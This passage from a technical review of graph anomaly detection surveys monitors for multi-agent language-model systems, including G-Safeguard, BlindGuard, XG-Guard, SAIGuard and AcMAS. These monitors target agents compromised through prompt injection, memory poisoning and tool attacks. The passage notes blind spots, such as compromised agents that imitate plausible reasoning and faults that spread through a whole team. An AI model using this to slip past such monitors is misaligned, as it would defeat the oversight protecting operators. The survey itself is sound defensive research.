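| Egonet of 21 nodes | Edges | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 20 | 16.4 |
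| As predicted | 80 | 0 |
| Slightly denser than predicted | 90 | 2.7 |
| Clique | 210 | 12.8 |

Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, had the highest score of any Enron employee. He had over 1,000 contacts, none of whom had e-mailed one another.

OddBall applies the same idea to other pairs of features. Comparing an egonet's total weight with its number of links can reveal a phone that keeps redialling. Another comparison finds egonets in which one link outweighs all the others, as when a stalker repeatedly calls the same person. A node's point can lie on the curve but far from all the other points, so OddBall adds a second score that measures how isolated each point is.

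These examples show that OddBall finds nodes with striking connections, but they do not give an error rate. Many of the nodes have an innocent explanation. In a graph of internet routing, the top three were the large providers Verizon, Sprint and AT&T, whose business is to connect networks that have no direct links. An agent that hands out work to 20 others that never contact one another would also be the centre of a star. Its score would be informative only when compared with the scores of other agents that do the same job.

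### Dense blocks

Fraudsters often use many accounts on the same few targets, for example to write fake reviews of the same products. In a graph that links accounts to products, this creates a dense block, which is a set of accounts and products with far more links among them than chance would produce. Each account and product in the block may look ordinary on its own.

Suppose a website has 1,000 accounts and 1,000 products, and each review is a link between an account and a product. Ordinary accounts write five reviews on average, though some write 20 or more, and popular products get 30 or more. A fraudster controls 30 accounts, and each of them reviews the same 20 products. A common measure of density is the number of links divided by the number of nodes. For these 30 accounts and 20 products it is 600/50, or 12, compared with about 2.7 for the whole graph. If 30 ordinary accounts chose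 products at random, they would write about three reviews of those 20 products in total.

A simple algorithm can search for the block without knowing its members:

1. Start with the whole graph and calculate its density.
2. Remove the node with the fewest remaining links, and calculate the density again.
3. Repeat until no nodes remain, then return the densest set found along the way.

This always finds a set at least half as dense as the densest one. Slower algorithms can find the densest set exactly, as long as the analyst does not fix its size in advance. Fixing the size makes the problem much harder, as in the earlier example of an unknown group of exactly 50 agents.

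Adding honest-looking reviews of other products does not help the fraudster much, because the 600 links inside the block remain. It helps more to spread those 600 reviews over more accounts. If 300 accounts write two reviews each, the density falls to 600/320, or about 1.9, which is below that of the whole graph, but the fraudster then needs ten times as many accounts.

Honest people also form dense blocks, as when a band's fans all review its albums. FRAUDAR, a method from 2016, gives less weight to links to popular targets, since many people have good reasons to link to them. In a company's agent system, the densest block might be a project team whose agents all edit the same files.

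### Graph neural networks

The methods described so far use features or patterns that researchers chose by hand. A graph neural network instead learns a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's attributes with those of its neighbours.

DOMINANT, which Ding, Li and colleagues published in 2019, is an autoencoder for graphs. It detects anomalies in three steps:

1. A graph neural network compresses each node's attributes and surroundings into a short list of numbers.
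2. From these lists, the model reconstructs the attributes of every node and predicts which nodes are linked. It predicts a link when two nodes have similar lists.
3. Each node's anomaly score combines the two reconstruction errors, α × (error in attributes) + (1 − α) × (error in links), where the analyst chooses α between 0 and 1.

Like other unsupervised methods, DOMINANT assumes most of the data are normal. It also needs a lot of memory, because it makes a prediction for every possible pair of nodes. In *GAD in the Wild* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues ran it on a Twitter graph of 47,712 nodes, whose table of possible links has about 2.3 billion entries. DOMINANT used about 44 gigabytes, nearly all the memory on their graphics card.

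TAM (Qiao and Pang, 2023) uses a more direct measure called local affinity, which is the average similarity between a node's representation and those of its neighbours. A low value is anomalous. A node whose similarities to its four neighbours are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 has an affinity of 0.85, while a stolen account whose similarities are all about 0.2 has an affinity of about 0.2. TAM trains a neural network to maximise affinity across the graph. Since most links connect normal nodes, training raises the affinity of normal nodes most.

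Combining neighbours' attributes can hide an anomaly. Suppose an anomalous node has the value 10, every other node has the value 0, and each node has four neighbours. Replacing each node's value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values gives the anomalous node (10 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 2. Each of its neighbours also gets 2, because the anomalous node is one of the five values in its average, so the anomalous node now looks the same as the nodes around it. TAM reduces this problem by removing links between very dissimilar nodes before it combines their attributes. It repeats the removal to produce several versions of the graph and averages the scores.

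### When neighbours are not alike

TAM depends on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble one another. DOMINANT partly depends on it too, because it assumes that linked nodes have similar representations. Homophily is a reasonable assumption for friends, who often share interests, and for papers, which often cite others on the same subject, but it can fail in two ways.

First, anomalous nodes may link mainly to each other. Suppose honest accounts have an affinity of about 0.8. A fraudulent account with ten honest neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.1, has an affinity of 0.1 and is easy to find. If eight of the ten are also fraudulent, with a similarity of 0.9, its affinity rises to 0.74, which is nearly normal. A search for dense blocks might work better, since the fraudulent accounts have many links to each other.

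Second, normal neighbours may have different roles. Buyers deal with sellers, and a planning agent deals with coders and testers. If a planner's similarity to each of its ten coders is 0.3, TAM would give it a low affinity even though it is doing its job. A planner that started writing code itself might become more similar to its neighbours and so look more normal.

*NK-GAD* (2026) argues that unsupervised methods overlook how often linked nodes have different attributes in real graphs, and adds information about neighbours' features to correct this. *Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning* (2025) also targets such graphs, using several spherical boundaries around normal nodes instead of one. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026), in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, address a related problem in fraud data, where most of a fraudulent account's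 neighbours can be honest. Their detector picks the neighbours whose attributes are most similar to the account's own, so that the honest majority does not obscure the other fraudsters.

### How deep methods compare with simple ones

Graph neural networks do not always beat simpler methods, even with some labelled examples. *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba, 2026) compared detectors on 17 data sets, using 20 labelled anomalies and 80 labelled normal nodes from each. One detector was a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. Its input was each node's attributes, the average attributes of its neighbours, and the averages one step further out.

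Without tuning, the random forest had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.332, while the best of four graph neural networks reached 0.299. The best detector overall, at 0.390, was a large neural network pretrained on tables which, like the random forest, took a table of graph features as input. The advantage therefore seems to come more from first summarising the neighbourhood in a table than from avoiding deep learning. Tuning might have helped the graph networks, since it added about three points to the tree methods.

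#### Injected and natural anomalies

Many graphs have no known anomalies, so researchers often create some. *BOND* (2022), a benchmark of unsupervised methods, used data sets with natural anomalies and injected anomalies into three real data sets that had none. Researchers usually inject anomalies by turning small groups of nodes into cliques and replacing the attributes of other nodes with those of a very different node.

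Both changes leave obvious traces. Papers in the PubMed citation network have about 4.5 links on average, but a paper in an injected clique of 15 has at least 14, so counting links can find it. The attribute change copies values from the most distant of 50 random nodes, which tends to select nodes with unusually large attribute values.

*Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Multi-Hypersphere Heterophilic Graph Learning* reports that counting each node's links worked better than most competing methods on injected anomalies. Autoencoders generally did better than methods that draw a boundary around normal nodes on injected anomalies, but worse on natural ones. Natural anomalies were much harder for every type of method.

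Perosino and colleagues tested the effect of the recipe by taking the new attributes from a single random donor instead of the most distant of 50. Most detectors then stopped finding the altered nodes. The detectors may have been relying on the traces, although a random donor also makes the change smaller and harder to detect.

Other studies create anomalies by relabelling the rarest categories of node as anomalous. Hossain and colleagues found that this can exaggerate progress. Researchers often report a detector's score from the point in training where it did best on the test data, a point nobody could identify in real use. This practice raised the AUC of Hossain and colleagues' own detector by 0.045 to 0.080 on three small relabelled graphs, but by only 0.002 to 0.014 on three graphs with real fraud. Without it, the best of the three detectors they compared had an AUC of 0.74 on Yelp reviews,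 0.92 on financial accounts and 0.95 on Amazon reviewers. Deep methods can therefore work well on some natural anomalies, at least when they have 50 labelled examples of fraud to learn from.

Simple baselines are also important when testing detectors on whole graphs. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) examines tests that treat graphs from one collection as normal and graphs from another as anomalous. On one pair of protein data sets, node count alone scored 66.7, while 12 trained detectors averaged 61.1 even with help from the test labels. A detector that seems to recognise abnormal teams of agents might likewise be responding only to their size.

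#### Rare anomalies and incomplete data

Zhou and colleagues tested nine graph detectors, some of them unsupervised, under more realistic conditions. When they reduced the share of anomalies to 0.1%, seven of the nine, including DOMINANT, found no anomalies in many of the tests. DOMINANT's AUC on a graph of credit customers also fell from 0.64 to 0.44, which is worse than chance, when half of the attributes were missing and replaced with median values.

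The detectors also had trouble with scale. On a social network of 5.8 million accounts, the only one that fitted in the graphics card's memory was an autoencoder that ignores links. Most companies' agent systems are presumably far smaller, so memory may be a smaller problem for them than the rarity of real faults.

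## Graph detectors tried on teams of language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have built graph detectors for teams of language-model agents, mostly to find agents that an attacker has taken over. These detectors work well in tests, but the tests are narrow. The text of the agents' messages also seems to matter more for detection than the links between agents.

### Turning a conversation into a graph

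Consider eight agents that discuss a multiple-choice question in rounds. In each round, every agent reads the latest replies from the agents linked to it and writes its own. Most detectors then work as follows:

1. Each agent becomes a node, and each channel from one agent to another becomes a directed edge.
2. A text-embedding model such as Sentence-BERT converts each reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
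3. The detector gives each agent an anomaly score based on its own embedding, those of its neighbours and sometimes those of the whole team.
4. The system cuts the links of the highest-scoring agents before the next round.

A simple rule gives a high anomaly score to agents whose replies have a low average similarity to the other agents' replies. Suppose five honest agents argue for the right answer and three compromised agents argue for the same wrong one. Replies on the same side have a similarity of 0.9, and replies on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.3. An honest agent's average similarity to the other seven is (4 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3)/7 = 0.64, and a compromised agent's is (2 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.3)/7 = 0.47. The compromised agents get the highest anomaly scores only because they are in the minority. If five of the eight agents were compromised, the three honest agents would get the highest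 scores.

This rule does not use the links between agents. Graph detectors also take the links into account, because an agent's neighbours may provide further evidence about it.

### SentinelAgent

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, use a more detailed graph, in which tools are nodes too and each edge is a timestamped message or tool call. An overseeing agent, itself built on a language model, makes three kinds of check:

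- **Nodes.** It checks whether each agent keeps to its role, for example by using only the tools it has permission to use.
- **Edges.** It checks whether a message contains hidden instructions or tries to change another agent's task.
- **Paths.** It compares each chain of steps with a library of known attack paths. If a chain matches, it checks the nodes and edges again with a stricter standard. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a human.

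The path check looks for known bad patterns, so it is not anomaly detection in the usual sense. He et al. decided against treating every unexpected path as suspicious because they concluded it would raise too many false alarms. Instead, a language model reads the descriptions of the agents and tools and proposes lists of normal and abnormal behaviour, which security experts then correct. This approach can work for a new system with no record of normal runs.

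He et al. tried SentinelAgent on an e-mail assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others. It caught two attacks on the e-mail assistant and one on Magentic-One. The attacks on the e-mail assistant followed the same route through the graph as legitimate replies, so SentinelAgent had to use the content of the messages and tool calls to find them. These case studies illustrate the method but do not measure how often it misses attacks or raises false alarms.

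### G-Safeguard

In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network to estimate the probability that each agent in a team is compromised. For labelled training data, they generated conversations in which they had instructed some agents to mislead the others. Each node in the graph represents an agent and contains an embedding of its current and earlier replies, and each edge contains a summary of the messages sent along it. The system cuts the outgoing links of risky agents, so they can still receive messages but not send them.

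The tests covered prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool attacks. A tool attack puts malicious instructions into a tool's output. Most later studies used the same three types of attack.

The main measure was the attack success rate, roughly the share of agents that give a wrong answer or carry out the attacker's instruction. In one test, agents running on GPT-4o mini were linked in a chain and answered common-sense questions. The success rate of prompt injection rose from 29% to 46% after three rounds without a defence, but ended at 27.5% with G-Safeguard. For tool attacks, the rate rose from 3% to 37% without a defence and stayed at 3% with G-Safeguard. When agents running on the larger GPT-4o solved maths problems, the rate fell from 14% to 11% even without a defence, so there was little to prevent, and G-Safeguard lowered it only to 10%.

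G-Safeguard's main weakness is that it needs labelled examples of the attack it is supposed to find, which a company rarely has before the attack happens. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on memory poisoning. Its average AUC was 0.61, compared with 0.95 in their main experiment on the same type of memory attack.

### BlindGuard

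BlindGuard learns only from normal conversations. Miao and colleagues call this unsupervised, though in the Chandola survey's terms it is semisupervised. The detector describes each agent by three embeddings: that of its own reply, the average over its neighbours' replies and the average over the whole team's.

Since the training data contain no attacks, Miao and colleagues create artificial ones by adding noise to some of the embeddings:

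corrupted embedding = x + α × ‖x‖ × (a random direction of length 1),

where x is the original embedding, ‖x‖ is its length and α sets the amount of noise. A neural network then learns to give normal agents similar representations and to separate them from the corrupted ones. In use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to the team, as in the earlier example.

The amount of noise affects how well the detector works. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to x, and the corrupted embedding has a similarity of about 1/√(1 + α²) to the original. With α = 0.8, the value the researchers chose, the similarity is 0.78. With α = 0.03 it is almost 1, so the network has hardly any difference to learn from, and the AUC in one test was only 0.52. With α = 10 the similarity is 0.10, which probably makes the corrupted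 embeddings too easy to distinguish for the network to learn much, and the AUC was 0.63. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.8 all gave AUCs between 0.73 and 0.75.

The main experiment combined six attack data sets with four ways of linking the agents (a chain, a tree, a star and a random network), giving 24 settings. BlindGuard's average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.99 for G-Safeguard trained on labelled attacks. On the unfamiliar memory attack, where G-Safeguard's AUC fell to 0.61, BlindGuard's was 0.76. BlindGuard lengthened a three-round conversation only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.56 minutes.

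Much of this performance comes from the text alone. Miao and colleagues also applied the scoring rule directly to the Sentence-BERT embeddings, with no training and no links. This simple method had an average AUC of 0.70 for prompt injection on common-sense questions, compared with 0.79 for BlindGuard. For memory poisoning on the same questions, the figures were 0.73 and 0.75. In the random network, the simple method was better at detecting prompt injection, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.75. In another test, on a different memory attack, BlindGuard did considerably worse without the neighbour and team averages. Context therefore seems to help, but part of that context is the team average, which can be calculated without a graph.

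BlindGuard's main errors were sometimes flagging honest agents that reasoned in an unusual style or added their own assumptions, and missing some compromised agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible-sounding doubts. However, when Miao and colleagues told compromised agents to imitate the reasoning behind the correct answer, the average AUC was still 0.79. The imitation may not have been very good, and an attacker who could test messages against the detector might do better.

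### XG-Guard

A compromised agent's reply may contain only a few suspicious words, which an embedding of the whole reply can hide. XG-Guard therefore examines both whole replies and individual tokens (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*).

The detector averages the agents' representations to get the "theme" of a conversation. An agent's anomaly score depends on its distance from this theme. Pan and colleagues train the network only on normal conversations. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation and to distinguish it from the theme of another conversation, which serves as an artificial anomaly.

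Each agent gets one score for its whole reply and another for its tokens. After standardising both, XG-Guard combines them as

final score = reply score + c × token score,

where c is the covariance between the two sets of scores. Suppose an agent has a reply score of 1.5 and a token score of 2. If c is 0.6, the final score is 2.7. If the two sets of scores tend to disagree and c is −0.4, the final score is only 0.7. This step is essential. On tool attacks in the tree layout, a simple average of the two scores had an AUC of 0.48, which is no better than chance. The reply score alone reached 0.91, and the full method reached nearly 1.

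XG-Guard's AUC averaged 0.95 over the same 24 settings, compared with 0.78 for BlindGuard in the same experiment. It exceeded 0.90 in 22 of the settings, not in all of them as Pan and colleagues write. The exceptions were prompt injection on common-sense questions in the chain (0.871) and the tree (0.898). Pan and colleagues used different training settings for different attack data sets, which a company facing an unknown attack could not do.

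The links between agents again made little difference. In all four layouts, the version without token scores had an AUC of 0.80 for prompt injection on common-sense questions and 0.91 for tool attacks. These figures would probably have varied if the detector had relied much on which agents were connected.

The token scores also show an analyst which words made an agent look suspicious. In the examples, XG-Guard highlighted phrases in which an agent pressed others to accept a claim or asked for personal details. It sometimes also highlighted punctuation marks, because their embeddings can absorb the meaning of nearby words. Agents that follow similar attack instructions may use similar phrases, so token scores might be less useful against a subtler attacker.

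### SAIGuard

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard examine an agent only after it has replied. This is too late if the agent has already sent private data to an outsider. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, instead estimate what a message would do before delivering it:

1. SAIGuard adds the message to the recipient's node in a copy of the graph.
2. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the other agents. Each layer of the network stands for one round of communication.
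3. A decoder, trained on normal runs, reconstructs the resulting state of each agent and of the whole team.
4. If any reconstruction error exceeds its threshold, SAIGuard blocks the message or asks the sender to write it again.

The threshold is the median error in normal runs plus 3 × 1.4826 × MAD, where MAD is the median distance of those errors from their median. For example, if the median error is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.01, the threshold is 0.144. The factor 1.4826 makes the rule equivalent to three standard deviations if the errors are Gaussian. A few extreme errors in the normal runs would hardly change this threshold, but they could greatly raise one based on the standard deviation.

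Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard on teams of eight agents with three attacks per run. They used the usual types of attack and one that altered messages in transit between honest agents. On average, the attack success rate was 35% without a defence, 17% with XG-Guard and 5% with SAIGuard. The teams correctly completed 64% of tasks without a defence, 80% with XG-Guard and 90% with SAIGuard.

SAIGuard also responds differently to an alarm, so these figures do not show that it is a better detector. It replaces a malicious prompt with a harmless one so that the agent can continue working, while the other systems cut the agent off. When Shi and colleagues measured detection separately on one memory-poisoning data set, SAIGuard had an F1 of 98.7%, compared with 96.0% without the simulated communication. The simulation removed about two-thirds of a small remaining error, but SAIGuard could recognise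 most malicious messages without it.

The argument for simulating the whole team rests partly on a pilot test with six agents. A tool attack changed each agent's internal representation by at most 3% but changed the combined representation by 52%. Shi and colleagues interpret this as small deviations growing through communication. But if the combined representation is a sum or an average, changes of at most 3% can produce a 52% change only when the agents' normal representations almost cancel one another out. The percentage would then be large mainly because the change is divided by a small number.

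### General-purpose detectors on agent graphs

The same studies also tested three detectors designed for ordinary graphs. DOMINANT scores nodes by reconstruction error, TAM looks for nodes that differ from their neighbours, and PREM compares each node with a summary of its neighbourhood. The studies used embeddings of the agents' replies as node attributes and otherwise left the detectors largely unchanged.

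They usually worked poorly. The table gives each detector's AUC from Miao and colleagues' experiment, averaged over the four layouts.

| Attack | DOMINANT | PREM | TAM | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common-sense questions | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Prompt injection, exam questions | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Prompt injection, maths problems | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
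| Tool attack | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Memory poisoning, retrieved documents | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Memory poisoning, common-sense questions | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Tool attacks are the main exception. DOMINANT and PREM detected them slightly better than BlindGuard, perhaps because a reply that carries out an unrelated tool request looks very different from the rest of the conversation. On the other attacks, the general detectors were often close to chance. For the two attacks on common-sense questions, they did worse than simply using the average similarity of untrained embeddings as a score.

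One reason is that the experimenters decide which agents are linked, and a compromised agent keeps the links it was given, so its position in the graph contains no evidence of the attack. Miao and colleagues similarly argue that general detectors look for unusual connections or neighbours, while a malicious agent differs in what it writes. A further problem for TAM is that messages spread a false claim to the attacker's neighbours, so a compromised agent and its neighbours may come to resemble each other.

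DOMINANT's AUC of 0.38 is worse than chance, so it tended to rank honest agents as more anomalous than compromised ones. Pan and colleagues found a lower average AUC of 0.30 for DOMINANT on the same type of attack. The three compromised agents may have written similar replies that were easy to reconstruct, while the honest agents' replies varied more.

Pan and colleagues otherwise got similar results, with averages of 0.59 for DOMINANT, 0.61 for PREM and 0.56 for TAM. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rui Miao and Yixin Liu co-wrote the BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard papers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide more independent support in *When Agents Go Rogue*, where PREM had an AUC of 0.85 on tool attacks but only about 0.50 on four other tests.

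The effect on the team's behaviour is less certain. DOMINANT reduced the average success rate of tool attacks from 44% to 15% in Miao and colleagues' experiment, but only from 54% to 52% in Shi and colleagues' experiment, which drew on the same collection of attacks. The two studies may have counted successful attacks differently. Over all four types of attack in Shi and colleagues' study, the general detectors reduced the average success rate from 35% to between 27% and 31%.

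### Eight agents, three of them compromised

Shi and colleagues describe a team of eight agents, three of them compromised, as the standard setting in this research. That is a far larger share than a company would normally expect, and the detectors' precision would be much lower if compromised agents were rare.

In the main tests, BlindGuard and XG-Guard also had the advantage of being set to flag the correct number of agents. Exactly three were compromised, and each detector flagged the three with the highest anomaly scores. When Miao and colleagues limited BlindGuard to two agents, the attack success rate in a random network was 34%, compared with 27% when it flagged three and 41% without a defence. They also tried a fixed threshold on the anomaly score, so that the number of flagged agents could vary. This worked about as well in the chain network, but in the star network the success rate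 of memory poisoning rose from 9% to 16%.

A detector that always flags three agents will isolate three honest ones when a team has no attackers. This did little harm in Miao and colleagues' test of such teams. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% on one set of questions and at 100% on another. But every agent in that test was answering the same question, so the team could easily spare some of them. Xu and colleagues tested a team in which five agents had different jobs, such as finding documents and choosing evidence. When G-Safeguard isolated suspected agents, the share of tasks the team completed fell from 96% to 68%.

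The attack success rate is also hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues define it as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so it can include ordinary mistakes. In several tests G-Safeguard had a perfect AUC, yet the attack success rate on common-sense questions was still 18% to 20%. Ordinary mistakes probably account for much of that, so a defence cannot be expected to bring the rate to zero.

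Some tests used larger teams. BlindGuard reduced the success rate of memory poisoning from 30% to 6% with 20 agents and from 21% to 4% with 50. Shi and colleagues tested teams of up to 80 agents, and SAIGuard had the lowest attack success rate at every size. Team size may therefore be a smaller problem than the artificial misbehaviour used in the tests. In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted the fault through a prompt, a tool or a memory, and the agents then answered short questions. The results provide little evidence about agents that make a mistake on their own during a long task.

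BlindGuard and XG-Guard use information about the team to find unusual individuals, so their scoring rules would also miss some of the failures that make whole-team monitoring necessary. For example, if conformity bias led all eight agents to the same wrong answer, every reply would be close to the theme of the conversation, and every agent would get a low anomaly score.

### AcMAS and the assumption of synchronised rounds

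G-Safeguard and BlindGuard assume that agents act in rounds. At the end of a round, every agent has replied once, so the detector can compare replies from the same stage of the conversation. Many real systems are asynchronous, meaning each agent starts when its task is ready. A coder may have sent five messages while a reviewer is still waiting for its first task. A graph built at that moment combines new messages with old ones, and some nodes may have no reply.

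AcMAS, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, avoids this problem by scoring each agent separately. It uses activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The method has three steps:

1. Record the activations in the model's final layer at the last token of each reply, using runs known to be normal.
2. Scale each list of activations to length 1 and average them to get a normal "prototype".
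3. Score each new reply as 1 minus its cosine similarity to the prototype, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds 0.12.

When agents act in rounds, AcMAS also updates the prototype with replies it has classified as normal. Otherwise, it keeps the prototype fixed.

Xu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.94 against 0.72 for graph methods when agents act in rounds, and 0.93 against 0.38 when they do not. The 0.72 is for G-Safeguard alone, while the 0.38 matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, so the two comparison figures are not equivalent. The next table gives each method's average over the five attack data sets.

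| Method | F1, in rounds | F1, asynchronous | AUC, in rounds | AUC, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| PREM | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| TAM | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

AcMAS is still clearly ahead, but its advantage in rounds is smaller by AUC than by F1, which suggests that part of the F1 difference comes from the choice of threshold. Xu and colleagues chose the AcMAS threshold using labelled examples of compromised agents, so the method depends partly on known attacks.

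The drop in the graph methods' performance shows that synchronised rounds are a bad assumption for asynchronous systems, but it doesn't show that relations between agents are unimportant.

Besides having no graph, AcMAS differs from the graph methods in two ways. It uses activations instead of embeddings of the replies, and it compares each agent with past normal runs instead of with its current teammates. Testing activations with and without a graph on the same runs would help separate these effects, as would scoring the text embeddings against past normal runs. Without such tests, it remains possible that the improvement comes mainly from the activations.

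AcMAS also uses relational information indirectly, because an agent's activations depend on everything in its input, including messages from other agents. Xu and colleagues argue that a malicious message changes the activations of the agent that receives it. AcMAS can detect this change without information about who sent the message.

The planted attacks also suit a method that scores agents individually, because each compromised agent may be unusual on its own. If a coder started sending files directly to the deployment agent while both agents otherwise worked normally, AcMAS would have no obvious way to detect it. SentinelAgent could in principle detect this even in an asynchronous system, because its graph consists of timestamped events and does not require rounds.

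Some of the asynchronous results are also puzzling. TAM's AUC fell from 0.44 to 0.21, when it should have moved towards 0.5 if irregular timing had merely made the graph uninformative. Reversing TAM's scores would have given a fairly good detector, with an AUC of 0.79. Honest agents with specialised jobs may have differed from their neighbours more than the compromised agents did. Xu and colleagues say that roles and links were identical in the two conditions, but they also say that asynchronous agents had role-specific prompts while synchronous ones typically shared a prompt. They do not explain how they adapted the graph methods to asynchronous runs.

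AcMAS also has a puzzling result. On one data set of multi-step questions, fixing the prototype lowered the round-based version's F1 from 0.95 to 0.87, yet the asynchronous version, which always has a fixed prototype, scored 0.93.

AcMAS's baseline also depends heavily on the task. When Xu and colleagues built the prototype from common-sense questions and tested it on tool tasks, AcMAS flagged every normal agent and its F1 was 0.49. If it also flagged every compromised agent, about a third of the agents were compromised. Adding 100 normal runs from the new task to the original 100 did not help. With 200 added, the false positive rate was still 16%, and with 300 it was 7%. Building a new prototype from the new task alone takes fewer runs, and Xu and colleagues say that 50 to 100 are enough. An agent that often changes tasks might need several prototypes.

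The calculation takes only a few milliseconds per reply, but it requires access to the model's activations. Companies have this access if they run an open-weight model on their own computers. Closed models normally don't expose their activations through an API, though their providers could run such a detector. Xu and colleagues argue that the limitation is acceptable because companies often keep their most sensitive work on local models. A team whose agents use different models would need a separate prototype for each model, because activations are not comparable across models. Xu and colleagues tested only teams in which every agent used the same model.

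## Broken or unexpected dependence between components

AcMAS scores each agent separately, so it can miss a fault in the relation between agents. An interaction anomaly is a change in how components depend on one another while each component stays in its normal range. In a waterworks, for example, a pump's speed and the flow in its pipe may both be normal, but if the flow no longer rises when the pump speeds up, the pipe may be leaking. An interaction anomaly can also occur when components that are normally independent start to move together.

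### Two sensors that stop agreeing

Suppose two sensors measure the temperature of the same tank, and their readings have a correlation of 0.95. One reading is now 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the other is 1.5 below. Neither is unusual by itself, because a Gaussian reading is at least that far from its mean 13% of the time. But readings this strongly correlated should not be three standard deviations apart.

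The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the pair is, given the correlation ρ. For standardised readings x and y, it is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

If two sensors' standardized readings have a correlation of 0.95, and one reads +1.5 while the other reads -1.5, their squared Mahalanobis distance is (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975, or 90. If the readings are Gaussian, only 1% of normal pairs exceed 9.2. If both sensors had read +1.5, the squared distance would have been only 2.3. A detector that ignored the correlation would give both pairs a squared distance of 4.5 and raise no alarm for either.

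A broken relation is much easier to detect than a new one. If the sensors' correlation fell from 0.95 to 0, about half of all pairs of readings would exceed the threshold, so an alarm would come almost at once. If two normally independent sensors developed a correlation of 0.95, only about 3% of pairs would exceed the threshold, compared with the usual 1%. To detect a new dependence, an analyst has to measure the correlation over many readings. About 25 pairs give an even chance of detecting a new correlation of 0.5 at the 1% level.

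### Bayesian networks

With many components, an analyst can model which ones directly influence which others. A Bayesian network does this by writing the probability of the whole system's state as a product,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ),

where a component's parents are the components that directly influence it. A state with a low probability is anomalous.

Suppose a web server is busy 30% of the time, and the database behind it is busy 98% of the time when the server is busy and 1% of the time when it is not. A busy server and an idle database are each normal on their own. If the two were independent, they would occur together 21% of the time, but the network gives this combination a probability of 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6%. The analyst can also use the small factor of 0.02 to trace the problem to the connection between the server and the database.

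Bronstein and colleagues (2001), whose work on internet services the Chandola survey cites, tried their Bayesian network on the e-mail service of their employer, Hewlett-Packard. It detected mail loops and a virus attack, but two kinds of incident on one service are little evidence of how well the method works elsewhere. The network also models only the links that someone has drawn or an algorithm has learned, so it may miss a new dependence between components that it treats as unconnected.

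### Prediction errors

Another approach predicts each component from the others and measures the error. In the temperature example, the best prediction for the first sensor is 0.95 times the second sensor's reading, or −1.43. The actual reading is 1.5, so the error is 2.93. This is more than nine times the standard deviation of the prediction error, which is √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31.

The graph deviation network, which Deng and Hooi published in 2021, does this for large systems. It learns which sensors behave alike, links each sensor to the most similar ones, and uses their recent readings to predict its next value. The anomaly score at each moment is

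max over i of (|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| − medianᵢ) / IQRᵢ,

where x̂ᵢ is the prediction for sensor i. The median and the interquartile range (IQR) describe that sensor's usual errors, so that sensors which are hard to predict do not dominate the score.

Deng and Hooi tested it on two water plants built for security research, where other researchers had staged attacks. In the treatment plant, which has 51 sensors and controls, it found 68% of the anomalous moments with a precision of 99%. In the distribution network, which has 127, it found 40% with a precision of 98%. Flaws in such benchmarks make these figures uncertain. In one attack, the intruder sent false flow readings that were within the meter's normal range. The largest prediction error appeared at a valve connected with the meter, so the alarm pointed to the right part of the plant but not to the falsified sensor.

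### Subsets of series that shift together

A fault may also shift several components slightly at the same time. Fisch, Eckley and Fearnhead (2019), in *Subset Multivariate Collective And Point Anomaly Detection*, describe a method called MVCAPA that looks for a window of time and a subset of series that shift together. It chooses the window and the subset J that maximise

Σ Sᵢ − P(|J|),

where the sum runs over the series in J, and raises an alarm if the result is positive. Sᵢ is the improvement in fit from giving series i its own mean during the window. For a standardised series, it equals the length of the window times the square of that mean. P is a penalty that grows with the number of series and corrects for multiple testing.

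Suppose a company monitors 100 series, and some of them average 0.8 standard deviations above normal for 20 readings. Each shifted series has an S of 20 × 0.8², or 12.8. One of Fisch and colleagues' penalties, with a fairly strict setting, is about 34 plus 9.2 for each series in the subset. One shifted series falls far short of the penalty and nine still fall short, but ten are just enough to raise an alarm. The method also has a lower penalty for shifts that affect most of the series.

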